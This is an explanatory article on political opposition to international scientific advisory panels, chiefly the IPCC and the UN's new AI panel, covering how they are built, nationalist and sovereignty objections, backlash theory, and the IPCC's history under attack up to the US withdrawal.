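# Political resistance to international scientific advisory bodies on global catastrophic risk

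## What are international scientific panels on catastrophic risk, and what power do they have?

An international scientific panel is a body of experts that assesses evidence for many governments and has no power to make rules. Since the 1950s, governments have created such panels for atomic radiation, climate change, species loss, nuclear war and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Several of these subjects count as global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could kill or seriously harm people worldwide. Severe pandemics and loss of control over advanced AI are also global catastrophic risks.

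Nuclear war illustrates why governments might want help estimating catastrophic risks. Guesses at the death toll range from nobody to everybody, according to *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a lecture announcement from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The lecturer, the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, thinks the explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, a number that is fairly easy to compute. The collapse of farming and social order afterwards could kill ten times as many, but that toll is hard to compute because it depends on how much smoke burning cities produce, how high the smoke rises and how crops respond. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, adds that even a limited exchange could raise food prices and knock out power and water systems far from any blast. So even a country with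 no nuclear weapons and no disputes with other countries has a stake in these estimates, and it may have no experts of its own who can check them.

### Advice, rules, inspections and money

An international scientific panel gives advice. It cannot fine anyone, enter a laboratory or hold back a grant. Other international bodies have different jobs. Some make rules, as the UN Security Council does when it orders sanctions that every member state must apply. Some inspect, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it sends people into nuclear plants to account for the uranium. Others, like the Green Climate Fund, hand out money. Arguments about scientific panels go wrong when people mix up these jobs.

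The UN's AI panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works under a similar restriction. The IPCC's procedures (2013) require its summaries to be relevant to policy but neutral about it. Its authors can describe what two degrees of warming would do to harvests, but they cannot tell a country to close its coal plants.

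States can still choose to make a panel's advice binding later. IPCC experts write guidelines for counting a country's greenhouse gas emissions, and the parties to the Paris Agreement have agreed that they must follow them.

States also decide beforehand what a panel may study. The AI panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the panel's work to the non-military domain, so autonomous weapons fall outside its remit.

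The World Health Organization (WHO) differs from these panels. It convenes scientific committees, but it also runs disease-control programmes and has functions under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that obliges states to report certain outbreaks. A politician who objects to the WHO may be objecting to its budget, programmes or legal functions and have no view on its science.

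### Two ways to build a panel

Panels differ mainly in how much control governments have over the text of their reports. The members of an intergovernmental panel are states, which approve its plans and the summaries of its reports. The experts on an independent panel serve in a personal capacity and publish without government approval.

| Body | Founded | Parent organisation | Design | Subject |
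|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) | 1955 | UN General Assembly | Intergovernmental; member states send scientists | Levels and effects of ionising radiation |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 1988 | World Meteorological Organization and UN Environment Programme | Intergovernmental | Climate change, its effects and possible responses |
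| Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) | 2012 | None; the UN Environment Programme provides the secretariat | Intergovernmental | Loss of species and ecosystems |
| Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War | 2024 | UN General Assembly | Independent; 21 experts | Physical and social consequences of a nuclear war |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 2025 | UN General Assembly | Independent; 40 experts | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |

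The two independent panels differ in who appoints them and how often they report. The Secretary-General alone appoints the nuclear experts, who serve until October 2027 and must write a single comprehensive report, according to the UN disarmament office's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (UNODA, 2025). The General Assembly appoints the AI experts, who must report to it every year.

### A climate report, from outline to approval

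Under the procedures of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments help shape a report before anyone starts writing it. Governments, accredited observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers (its Bureau) nominate experts for a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline. The member governments then decide in plenary whether to go ahead with the report, and agree its scope, schedule and budget. For a special report on extreme weather, the IPCC gathered more than 100 experts from 51 countries in Oslo in March 2009, and governments considered the plan in Antalya a month later.

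The Bureau of the relevant working group then chooses authors from lists submitted by governments and observer organisations, and it can add other experts known for their publications. It has to balance scientific views, regions and sexes, and include people both with and without IPCC experience. In a guide to how the IPCC writes its reports, Hicks and Ward counted 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries for the 2013 volume, plus more than 600 contributing authors.

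The draft then goes through two rounds of review. Outside experts review the first version, normally over eight weeks. Governments and experts review the second, and each government submits one combined set of comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so readers can see which changes each government requested.

Government approval makes this design intergovernmental. In Stockholm, from 23 September 2013, government delegates went through the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments only "accept" the chapters, which run to well over a thousand pages, without this line-by-line review, and the IPCC must print on the cover that they have not been approved in detail. The summary has to agree with the factual material in the chapters, which limits what delegates can put into it. After the session, however, the authors also adjust the chapters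 where the approved summary requires it.

As for the money, member governments agree the budget and pay voluntary contributions into a trust fund, and the authors work without a fee.

### An AI report, written in three months

The AI panel's first report went through a much shorter process. The UN's public call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed them. He then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. States could nominate people, but the resolution allowed no more than two members of any one nationality and no UN employees.

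The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March, and the UN released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after the members had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online (United Nations, 2026). No government reviewed the text line by line. The members had full discretion over the content, and the secretariat's editors answered to them on substance. The members describe the report as a broad consensus, with no member expected to endorse every point. Wider consultation with outside experts is to follow before the first comprehensive report, which is targeted for 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

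Its funding came from voluntary contributions by the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and by the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth.

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the panel for naming its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and for publishing no declarations of its members' individual interests. It also objects that the panel's secretariat sits inside a UN office with its own policy mandate, and that it is unclear whether states filter the text, as they do with the IPCC's summary. The UN has answered the last point, at least on paper, by stating in its FAQ that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The complaints about money and interests look stronger. Dignum is not an opponent of the project, having sat on the UN advisory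 body that proposed the panel, and the critics say they have no evidence of capture.

States keep some control over an independent panel. The General Assembly chooses the panel's members, hears from the co-chairs up to twice a year, and can reconsider the panel's terms at its 2027 session, but it gives up control over the wording of the panel's reports.

Line-by-line approval is slow and encourages governments to soften findings they dislike, but they will find it awkward to disown a summary their own delegates approved. An independent panel can write in three months what might take the IPCC years, but governments can easily dismiss the result because they had no part in the wording.

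Some compromises separate the people who write a report from those who advise on it or review it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the writing of the international report on advanced AI safety, which Britain commissioned outside the UN, and a panel with nominees from 30 countries advises him, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*. While states were still negotiating the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that experts draft the annual report and that a separate advisory council review it and add footnotes. Objectors could then have recorded their dissent without rewriting the findings.

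### What advice can change

A panel with no binding authority can still change what governments argue about, most plainly by giving them a shared estimate. When every delegation starts from the same range for sea-level rise, a delegate who prefers a lower figure has to explain where it came from. The estimate may be wrong, and a panel with a skewed membership could spread the same error to every government, so it matters who chooses its authors.

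Panels also affect the timetable and agenda of negotiations. The AI panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies and researchers that also has no regulatory power. The IPCC provides stronger evidence. In 2025 governments still disagreed over the schedule for its next reports, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a service that covers environmental talks. Many wanted all the main volumes ready for 2028, when the parties to the Paris Agreement take stock of their collective progress, while others wanted more time to review the drafts. The dispute continued over repeated sessions, which suggests that governments expected the reports to have an effect.

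Poorer states are most interested in how a panel affects their own standing. The AI panel's members write that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable AI models. Without a panel, these countries must rely on what the developers or a better-equipped ally choose to tell them. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, called for their full inclusion in shaping AI governance. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said shared knowledge would benefit developing countries in particular. Both statements are in the United Nations meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

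A report will not close the whole gap. A health ministry that has read a good summary of AI risks still cannot inspect the model its hospitals use. The AI panel synthesises existing research, so it relies on evidence that often comes from developers, which Tucker and colleagues identify as a weakness.

### Objection, contestation and backlash

Opponents of such panels hold different views, and the usual labels for them are often confused. Nationalists put their own nation's interests and self-government first. A nationalist government might fund an excellent climate institute at home but refuse to let foreigners comment on its energy policy. Anti-globalists oppose international institutions in general because they believe these institutions serve a transnational elite or foreign interests. They want to leave the climate panel, the health agency and the trade court alike, whatever each of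 them does. Populists set a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, which may include scientists. A candidate who tells miners that climate researchers live off scare stories at the miners' expense is making a populist argument. One person can hold all three views, but many nationalists are comfortable with experts from their own country.

The sovereignty objection is narrower than any of these. It is that an international body makes, or is preparing to make, decisions that belong to a state and its voters. A US delegate made this objection to the AI panel, saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," as quoted in the Philippine newspaper Inquirer.

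Legitimacy here means that governments or the public believe a panel has the right to do its work and does it properly. Opponents dispute a panel's legitimacy when they deny either of these. A finance minister who uses the IPCC's figures in a budget without having them redone is treating the IPCC as legitimate. But a government can reject a panel's authority while agreeing with its findings, or dispute the findings but remain a loyal member. It can also accept both and still oppose any action on the risk, perhaps because the action costs too much.

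Contestation is any open dispute over a body's authority, methods or findings, including disputes within its own rules. For example, the quarrel over the IPCC's timetable is bitter but within the panel's rules. Backlash is a stronger form of contestation that seeks to remove a body's authority or return to the time before it existed. An example would be a government that left a panel it had helped to found, stopped its payments and campaigned on undoing the whole arrangement.

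The standard reference for distinguishing between backlash and contestation is a pair of 2020 articles by the political scientists Karen Alter and Michael Zürn. *Conceptualising backlash politics* defines backlash by three elements that must occur together: the aim of returning to an earlier social condition, goals or tactics that break with accepted ways of doing politics, and enough reach to enter mainstream public debate. Nostalgia, emotional appeals and taboo-breaking often accompany and accelerate backlash, but they are not part of the definition. By this test, the US statement on the AI panel is contestation, because speaking against a new body in the General Assembly is a very ordinary diplomatic tactic.

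The second element is hard to apply. Quitting an organisation is lawful but rare, and it is unclear whether that makes it extraordinary. Speyer, in *Backlash*, objects that Alter and Zürn's definition is hard to distinguish from the familiar idea of norm contestation. She proposes defining backlash by who is resisting, as resistance by members of a group against its institutions and their fundamental norms. A founding state that turned against the IPCC's basic purpose would meet this definition, but a state that never joined would not, even if it objected strongly.

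Speyer's version is easier to apply to membership disputes, while Alter and Zürn's better distinguishes wanting to repair a panel from wanting to get rid of it. Their companion article, *Theorising backlash politics* (2020), sets out a first theory of how backlash works. They expect backlash to peter out, harden into a lasting political division, or bring back something like the earlier order.

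## Why do nationalists object to panels that only give advice?

Nationalists worry about what a scientific panel's advice may lead to and about the people who write it, though few think the panel can order their country to do anything.

John Bolton made an early and influential version of the nationalist case in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (2000). Bolton is an American lawyer who later served as US ambassador to the UN and as national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. He divided Americans into "Globalists", a small, educated group of academics, journalists, activists and officials, and "Americanists", who were nearly everyone else and had mostly never heard of global governance. He thought the Globalists had gained ground in health, labour, human rights and the environment because nobody was opposing them, and that the United States was losing constitutional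 autonomy and popular control as a result.

Bolton wrote mainly about courts, treaties and the use of force, but one of his examples involves only advice. A UN rapporteur, an expert sent to investigate and report, visited the United States and wrote forty pages on the death penalty. His recommendations included human rights training for judges, and no American official had to follow them. Bolton still objected, because he thought the rapporteur was using the UN's standing to reopen a question that American voters had settled. By this reasoning, a scientific panel should worry a nationalist more, because most people would trust several hundred climate scientists more than one rapporteur.

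Alternative for Germany (AfD), a nationalist party and the largest opposition group in the German parliament, applied similar reasoning to the IPCC in March 2026. Its motion *Beendigung der Mitwirkung der Bundesrepublik Deutschland am Zwischenstaatlichen Ausschuss für Klimaänderungen* (Hahn, Holm and colleagues) asked the government to leave the panel, stop paying for it and press the European Union to stop as well. Every other party on the environment committee voted against the motion.

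### Advice as the first step to regulation

The argument has four premises:

1. A panel describes a problem as serious and global.
2. Governments take that description as their reason to negotiate a treaty.
3. The treaty sets up permanent bodies, whose demands grow.
4. By the time voters notice, leaving is too costly, or judges apply the new standards anyway.

The political scientist Jeremy Rabkin has done most to defend the later premises. In *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty* (2005), he calls "governance" an evasive word for something that coordinates people without openly compelling them. He warns that the European Union began as a set of treaties and now has a court that claims power to override national constitutions. He also points to the UN Human Rights Committee, which claimed that a country could be bound by treaty provisions it had expressly declined to accept. The worry isn't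 confined to nationalists. The international lawyer José Alvarez argued in a 2007 speech that the three hundred or so international organisations engage in forms of law-making.

The history of climate policy supports the first two premises. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the new IPCC in December 1988, it already asked the panel to consider elements for a possible climate convention. The IPCC finished its first report in August 1990, the Assembly opened negotiations that December, and governments signed the UN climate convention at Rio in June 1992.

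The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone supports Bolton's argument even better. It requires governments to regularly review their limits on ozone-destroying chemicals based on expert assessments. If they can't agree, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds the minority without new ratification.

But states could stop along the way, and several did. The 1992 convention contains no binding emission limits, largely because the United States refused them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did, but President Clinton never sent it to the Senate, which had voted 95–0 against any such deal that exempted developing countries. The ozone voting rule binds only states that ratified it. Some of Bolton's own examples also show states refusing. By his account, the codes of conduct that poorer states wanted for multinational companies largely failed because rich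 countries refused to take part, and the Senate rejected a nuclear test ban in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

Panels are harder to defend as purely advisory when courts give their findings legal force. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the government cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The figure came from a range in a 2007 IPCC report, and judges made it binding through the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Netherlands had ratified decades earlier. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klimaschutz, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (Aeikens, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany's Social Democrats told the environment committee that the IPCC passes no laws. This is true, but it doesn't answer Dutch voters who ask where their government's 25% target came from.

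Leaving the IPCC wouldn't help that voter, though, because a judge can cite a published report whether or not the government helped to approve it. The disputed premise is therefore the last one, that voters lose their chance to refuse. They mostly keep that chance in dealings between governments, but they may lose it in the courts. The remedy for that lies in domestic law and human rights treaties.

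### Experts and the questions that belong to voters

A report on a catastrophic risk usually contains value judgements that science can't settle, such as how much weight to give people born in 2100, or whether a small chance of ruin is worse than a certain loss. Voters can remove a minister who makes these judgements badly, but not a report's lead author. If experts build their judgements into a number and governments treat it as science, voters have no say in the choice and don't know that there was one.

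Hahn and colleagues make a version of this argument. They complain that the IPCC's summaries hide minority views and that officials treat model output as established fact. They want a national advisory body that strictly separates empirical findings, model projections, value judgements and policy options, and that publishes its data and assumptions. Many climate scientists would support that proposal.

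The AfD's 2025 manifesto is much blunter than the motion, which mostly disputes the panel's methods. In a translation by the climate news site Carbon Brief, the manifesto calls the scientific consensus "politically constructed" and claims that humans cannot protect the climate. So the party rejects the panel's authority, its findings and action on the risk.

Experts do make value judgements in technical chapters. For the IPCC's second assessment, in 1995, economists put a much lower monetary value on a statistical life in a poor country than in a rich one. They based these values on what people would pay to avoid danger, and poor people can pay less. India and other developing countries protested. The summary that governments approved recorded no consensus on how to value statistical lives.

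In this case line-by-line approval did what the critics want, since governments spotted a value judgement and refused to endorse it. The IPCC has also left the largest value question, how much warming is too much, to politicians. The 1992 convention commits states to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and governments later chose two degrees of warming as the limit.

The two sides disagree about whether anyone can separate facts from values as cleanly as the AfD proposes. If it is possible, the IPCC could do it too, and if it isn't, a panel in Berlin would use much the same models, with the same value judgements built into them. The AfD's argument is therefore a good reason to change how panels write, but not a good reason to leave them.

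Bolton also argues that campaign groups that lose an argument at home get a second chance to make it at international meetings, where they sit almost as equals of elected governments. The Social Democrats listed the IPCC's 250-odd observer organisations as one of its safeguards, but Bolton would presumably consider them a defect. In *Building Global Democracy*, a reply to Bolton's essay, Slaughter (2000) agreed that such groups don't necessarily represent the world's peoples. She proposed bringing in national legislators, whom the designers of international institutions often leave out, through networks that the UN would host.

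### Rivals with a vote

Rabkin observes that a dictatorship's seat at the UN counts for as much as a democracy's. He argues that repressive governments sought places on the UN Human Rights Commission so they could condemn their enemies and deflect criticism of themselves. For a scientific panel, the worry is that a hostile government will nominate authors and edit summaries that affect its competitors' industries, and that its edits will be published as science.

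Funding is another source of influence. In *Austritt Deutschlands aus der WHO und Neuausrichtung internationaler Gesundheitskooperation*, a motion for Germany to leave the WHO, Sichert, Baum and colleagues (2025) argue that whoever pays for an organisation helps to shape it, and that China has become the WHO's largest funder. They date this to 2024, which looks too early because Trump did not order the American exit until January 2025.

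The best reply is that a rival government has limited control over what a panel's report says. At an IPCC approval session, a government can hold up a sentence or weaken it, but it can't easily insert a claim that the chapters don't support. The likely damage is a vaguer report, which is bad but hardly a way to cripple a competitor. On the UN's AI panel, a rival government can't edit the text at all.

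Leaving may also make the problem worse. Sichert and colleagues themselves attribute China's rise at the WHO to the fall in American contributions. Nationalists can answer that a body matters less once the US has left. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, assumes this in *Withdrawal from Wasteful, Ineffective, or Harmful International Organizations* (2026), the statement announcing the US withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC. He refuses to keep lending them "the legitimizing weight of our participation". The assumption might hold for some small agencies, but it seems less likely to hold for the IPCC, which has nearly 200 member governments. If Germany left alone, it would probably lose more influence than the panel would.

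### Cost and drift

Rubio also argues that a practical framework for peace and cooperation has grown into a "sprawling architecture of global governance". The Washington Examiner's *Rubio defends Trump withdrawal from 66 international orgs* reports his objection to treating the American taxpayer as "the world's underwriter". In a memo quoted in Fox News' *State Department declares international bureaucracies no longer get blank checks from US*, he describes hundreds of opaque organisations with overlapping mandates.

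Bolton had made the point about drift a quarter of a century earlier. In 1981 the WHO adopted a code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with the United States against, and by 2000 it was working on a tobacco convention. Rabkin thought that anyone reviewing the UN's activities might think securing peace was a sideline. This sort of growth happens because officials and their supporters benefit from each new task, and no single government saves much by blocking it.

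The complaint about money is weak against the IPCC, whose authors are unpaid and whose funding comes from voluntary contributions. Christian Democrats told the committee that Germany pays an average share for an industrial country in the EU. In response to the American withdrawals, a UN spokesperson called assessed contributions a legal obligation under the UN Charter. That obligation applies to the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets, so it doesn't require any country to fund the IPCC.

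Governments control the outline of an IPCC report, which keeps it from drifting far from its subject. But governments can also widen a body's work themselves, and in a body that votes, they can do so over a minority's objections, as the 118–1 vote shows. Rubio blames elite networks and captured institutions for the expansion, but much of it seems to be what other governments wanted.

### Alarm and the leading state

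The fifth argument, which none of these writers sets out in full, is that a state that leads in a technology has the most to lose from restraint, while the states behind it lose little and gain time to catch up. Many governments therefore have a reason to welcome alarming findings whether or not they believe them.

Rabkin writes that weaker states like to claim a veto over American force because it gives them leverage they would otherwise lack. He also argues that nations judge the same threat differently, depending on how exposed they are and what they can do about it, so there is no reason to expect an international consensus to strike the right balance. Bolton recalls that the Group of 77 developing countries once declared that technology was "part of the universal human heritage" and that every nation had a right of access to it. An American official who hears the same group ask for full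 inclusion in governing AI may well remember this.

The nationalist argument applies even without a treaty, and in this form it is hard to dismiss. Campaigners, regulators and courts in an open society can use a frightening report, while a dictatorship can ignore it or keep it out of the newspapers. The leading country might then slow down alone.

One reply is that the leading state usually supplies many of the experts, so it has more influence on the findings than its single seat suggests. It also faces the danger itself, and may be the first to suffer an accident. Restraint doesn't always hurt the leader, either. The United States pushed hard for the Montreal Protocol, and DuPont, its largest maker of the banned chemicals, went on to sell substitutes.

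The underlying disagreement is about whether the panel's alarm is justified. A leading country that acts on the warning gives up an advantage for nothing if the panel has exaggerated, but if the panel is right, the country avoids a disaster and has a shared finding to show its rivals. Telling which is true requires examining the evidence, so an objection to the panel's authority depends on its findings.

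### The same complaints with opposite remedies

Poorer states have long complained that scientists from rich countries dominate these panels. When the IPCC chose authors for its sixth assessment in 2018, 44% came from developing countries and former communist economies, up from 37% in the previous round. More than four-fifths of the world's people live in those countries. The 1995 quarrel over the value of a life shows why this matters to them.

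A nationalist in Germany and an official in Delhi can therefore agree that foreigners' values have influenced a supposedly neutral report. The official wants more authors from the global South, with money to train them, whereas Bolton and Rabkin think that poorer and less democratic states already have too much say in international bodies.

Scholars who criticise rule by experts worry that technical advice can close off political choices. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished advisers who narrow the options towards one they favour from advisers who lay out the whole range. Climate scenarios are a standard example. Most of those in the IPCC's 2014 report that kept warming below two degrees assumed that people would later remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, using methods nobody had tried at that scale. Critics complained that the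 modellers had presented a gamble as a plan. These critics generally want panels to show more scenarios and more disagreement, and to include other disciplines.

The AfD borrows from this literature. Its motion cites Pielke and supports the charge of one-sidedness with a 2007 article in *Science* by Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues. The Greens told the committee that the AfD had reversed the article's meaning, and they were mostly right. Oppenheimer and his colleagues did argue that the search for consensus can hide what some experts think, which is the AfD's point. But they feared the IPCC was playing down the more extreme possibilities, such as a faster loss of polar ice. The AfD replied that a motion isn't a scientific treatise and may cite any source that raises a problem.

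The Left party came closest to the AfD's criticism of the IPCC. Its members told the committee that the IPCC is a political body that leaves out unwelcome scenarios and conclusions, but they wanted Germany to take the panel's warnings more seriously and all states to act together.

### Why the objections grew

Political scientists offer two main explanations for the growth of this opposition. In the first, Michael Zürn argues that as international bodies gained authority, especially after the cold war, more people noticed them, argued about them in public and made demands of them. He calls this politicisation. Institutions that justify their power by expertise are badly prepared for it, because they have no voters of their own to appeal to. In his account, a body can have authority without making binding rules if states defer to its judgement. That would explain why people attack a panel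 with no formal power, and the AfD's motion does open with the IPCC's influence on German debates, laws and administrative decisions. Bolton, as an opponent of these bodies, described a similar change when he warned the Globalists that their years without opposition were over.

Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argue that many problems are easier to manage on a large scale, but people want to govern themselves within a community they feel they belong to. While European integration was a technical matter, most voters left it to their governments. Once it touched on national identity, parties of the nationalist right could win votes by opposing it. Hooghe and Marks see this as a lasting political divide, separate from the old one over taxes and welfare, in which education and attachment to the nation strongly predict which side a person takes.

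If Zürn is right, a panel could win over some opponents by being more open and giving them a proper way to object. If Hooghe and Marks are right, better procedures won't do much to win over voters who dislike having foreigners on the panel. Rubio's attack on "elite networks" fits Hooghe and Marks's account better, while the AfD's demand for published assumptions fits Zürn's. Both theories are based largely on bodies that make rules, above all the European Union, so it is uncertain how well they apply to a panel that only writes reports.

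## How has the UN climate panel (IPCC) fared under political attack?

Politicians and campaigners have attacked the IPCC since the mid-1990s. For thirty years, the attacks led mostly to changes in its rules, and the panel kept its members, most of its funding and its place in climate negotiations. In 2025, its largest donor stopped funding it and attending its meetings. By then, several of the remaining members had spent a year blocking the schedule for its next reports.

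### A panel that governments asked for

In October 1985 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, to discuss greenhouse gases. They came in a personal capacity, warned that the next century could bring greater warming than any in human history, and urged governments to consider a treaty. The meeting's sponsors then appointed a handful of experts, none of them chosen by a government, to follow the subject.

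This made the US government uneasy, according to Shardul Agrawala's history *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1998). Some officials were open to a treaty, while the Energy Department thought the Villach findings too weak to support one. Both camps could accept an assessment by experts whom governments would nominate. It looked like action, put off the treaty, and took the subject out of the hands of unofficial scientists. The United States pressed for it, partly because it wanted control over the subject, and the IPCC held its first session in November 1988.

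A conservative American administration helped shape the IPCC, which American nationalists now reject as global governance. After the US withdrawal, Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a former IPCC vice-chair, credited the panel's creation to an agreement between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher.

Governments can also influence the panel from inside, and the US has done so. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House whether Robert Watson, the panel's outspoken chair, could be replaced. The next year the Bush administration declined to back Watson for a second term, and he lost to Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer whom Washington supported. The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* mentions leaked diplomatic cables that exposed a later case, in which American officials manoeuvred to get their own candidate elected as a co-chair.

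### The 1995 chapter

In its second assessment, the IPCC concluded for the first time that people were probably already changing the climate. Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates fought hard against this conclusion at a session in Madrid in November 1995, and the meeting settled on the phrase "discernible human influence" for the summary. Benjamin Santer, lead author of the underlying chapter, then revised the chapter to match the summary and to answer governments' comments.

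In the Wall Street Journal in June 1996, Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC of deleting scientists' doubts from a text they had already accepted. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and car companies, made much the same charge.

Seitz was right that the chapter had changed late in the process. But the IPCC expected such changes, and the published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. The IPCC's rules were weak on who should check these changes. In 1999 it rewrote its procedures and gave each chapter review editors, who must make sure that the authors deal properly with reviewers' comments.

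### Emails, glaciers and an outside review

In November 2009, shortly before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one, the unit's director, Phil Jones, promised to keep two papers he thought poor out of the IPCC's 2007 report, which cited both anyway. Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator told the BBC that the emails showed there was no link between human activity and climate change. In 2010 a British inquiry led by Muir Russell found that the scientists had been honest but not open enough about their work. Polls in Britain and the United States recorded less concern about the climate around this time, though researchers dispute how much the emails contributed.

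The IPCC then had to admit a mistake of its own. Its 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which is far too early. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but it stayed in. Pachauri had also called an Indian government paper "voodoo science" when it disputed the alarm about the glaciers.

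The mistake was in a regional chapter, not in the summary that governments approve line by line. It still did a lot of harm, because the panel's main argument for being trusted is that its procedures catch such mistakes.

The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review those procedures. Its committee reported in August 2010 that the process had worked well overall, but that the IPCC needed better management and should handle reviewers' comments, uncertainty and unpublished sources more carefully. Over the next two years, the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting errors, a conflict-of-interest policy and term limits for its leaders. It also set up an executive committee, but without the outside members the Council had wanted.

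These were improvements, and critics can fairly claim some credit for them. They didn't win over the opponents who disliked the panel's conclusions.

### The money and the word "welcome"

In February 2011 the US House of Representatives voted 244–179 to bar contributions to the IPCC. The ban never took effect because the Senate rejected the spending bill that contained it. The first Trump administration did cut American contributions in 2017. Other countries gave more, and the United States later resumed paying, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the US withdrawal.

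Governments next fought over whether to endorse an IPCC special report on 1.5 °C of warming. IPCC members, including the United States, approved the report's summary in October 2018, but American officials added that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. At the UN climate conference in Poland that December, most states wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only agree to "note" it. According to an article in The Conversation, they worried that their approval would look like official endorsement of the 1.5 °C goal. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion".

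The four did this by objecting to what the findings implied for policy, without having to dispute any of the findings. It doesn't seem to have worked, since the report made headlines around the world and governments put the 1.5 °C goal at the centre of their agreement in Glasgow three years later.

### The American exit

In February 2025 the second Trump administration stopped its delegation from travelling to an IPCC session in Hangzhou, China. The delegation was to include Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist, who co-chairs the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions. NASA also ended its contract for the staff who supported that group and abolished the post of chief scientist. The United States had attended every plenary since 1988, but it missed the sessions in Hangzhou and, in October, Lima. It also nominated no authors for the seventh assessment.

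The presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 mostly confirmed an American departure from the IPCC that was almost a year old. It ordered American agencies to withdraw from 31 UN bodies and 35 others, including the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES. Dialogue Earth's *Trump abandons international climate, biodiversity and energy bodies* quotes the White House as complaining that many of them promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". Trump also calls climate change a hoax. His government therefore rejects the panel's authority, its findings and action on climate change, as the AfD does in Germany.

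Leaving the IPCC has very little legal effect. The same memorandum covered the 1992 UN climate convention, a treaty that a state leaves by giving written notice and waiting a year. American lawyers disagree about whether a president can do this without the Senate. The IPCC has no such procedure. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part, and a government that wants to leave stops attending, nominating experts and paying. A later president could return by sending a delegation to the next session.

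IPBES's chair, David Obura, said his organisation had received no formal notice from Washington. He accepted that governments may withdraw from such bodies, but said this "does not change the science".

By sending no delegate to the line-by-line approval, the US government gives up its say over the wording of the next IPCC reports. *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026) quotes Pamela McElwee of Rutgers University, who thinks this absence hurts American interests. Robert Kopp, a climate scientist also at Rutgers, wonders whether it matters much, since this administration won't negotiate on climate anyway. Kopp has a point about the next few years, but the summaries will still be in use under later presidents, who will have had no part in approving them.

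### American scientists and the missing money

American scientists still take part in the IPCC. A group of universities formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC to nominate authors in the government's place. It nominated 282 people in 2025, and the IPCC chose 63 US scientists, according to Harvey and Schonhardt. Carbon Brief counts 55 authors with American affiliations across the three main reports. American charities paid the travel costs of nearly 50 who attended an authors' meeting in December 2025, IPCC chair Jim Skea said in an interview carried by SpaceDaily.

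The loss is concentrated among government scientists. McElwee says the number of federal researchers willing to be nominated "dropped precipitously", and agencies such as NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration used to supply many of the American authors.

US funding has been harder to replace. The United States gave about $1.8 million in 2024 and nothing in 2025. Germany, the second-largest donor in 2024, gave $383,000 that year. Over the panel's history, the US has supplied around 30% of voluntary contributions, or about $67 million, which is more than four times as much as the European Union, the next-largest direct donor.

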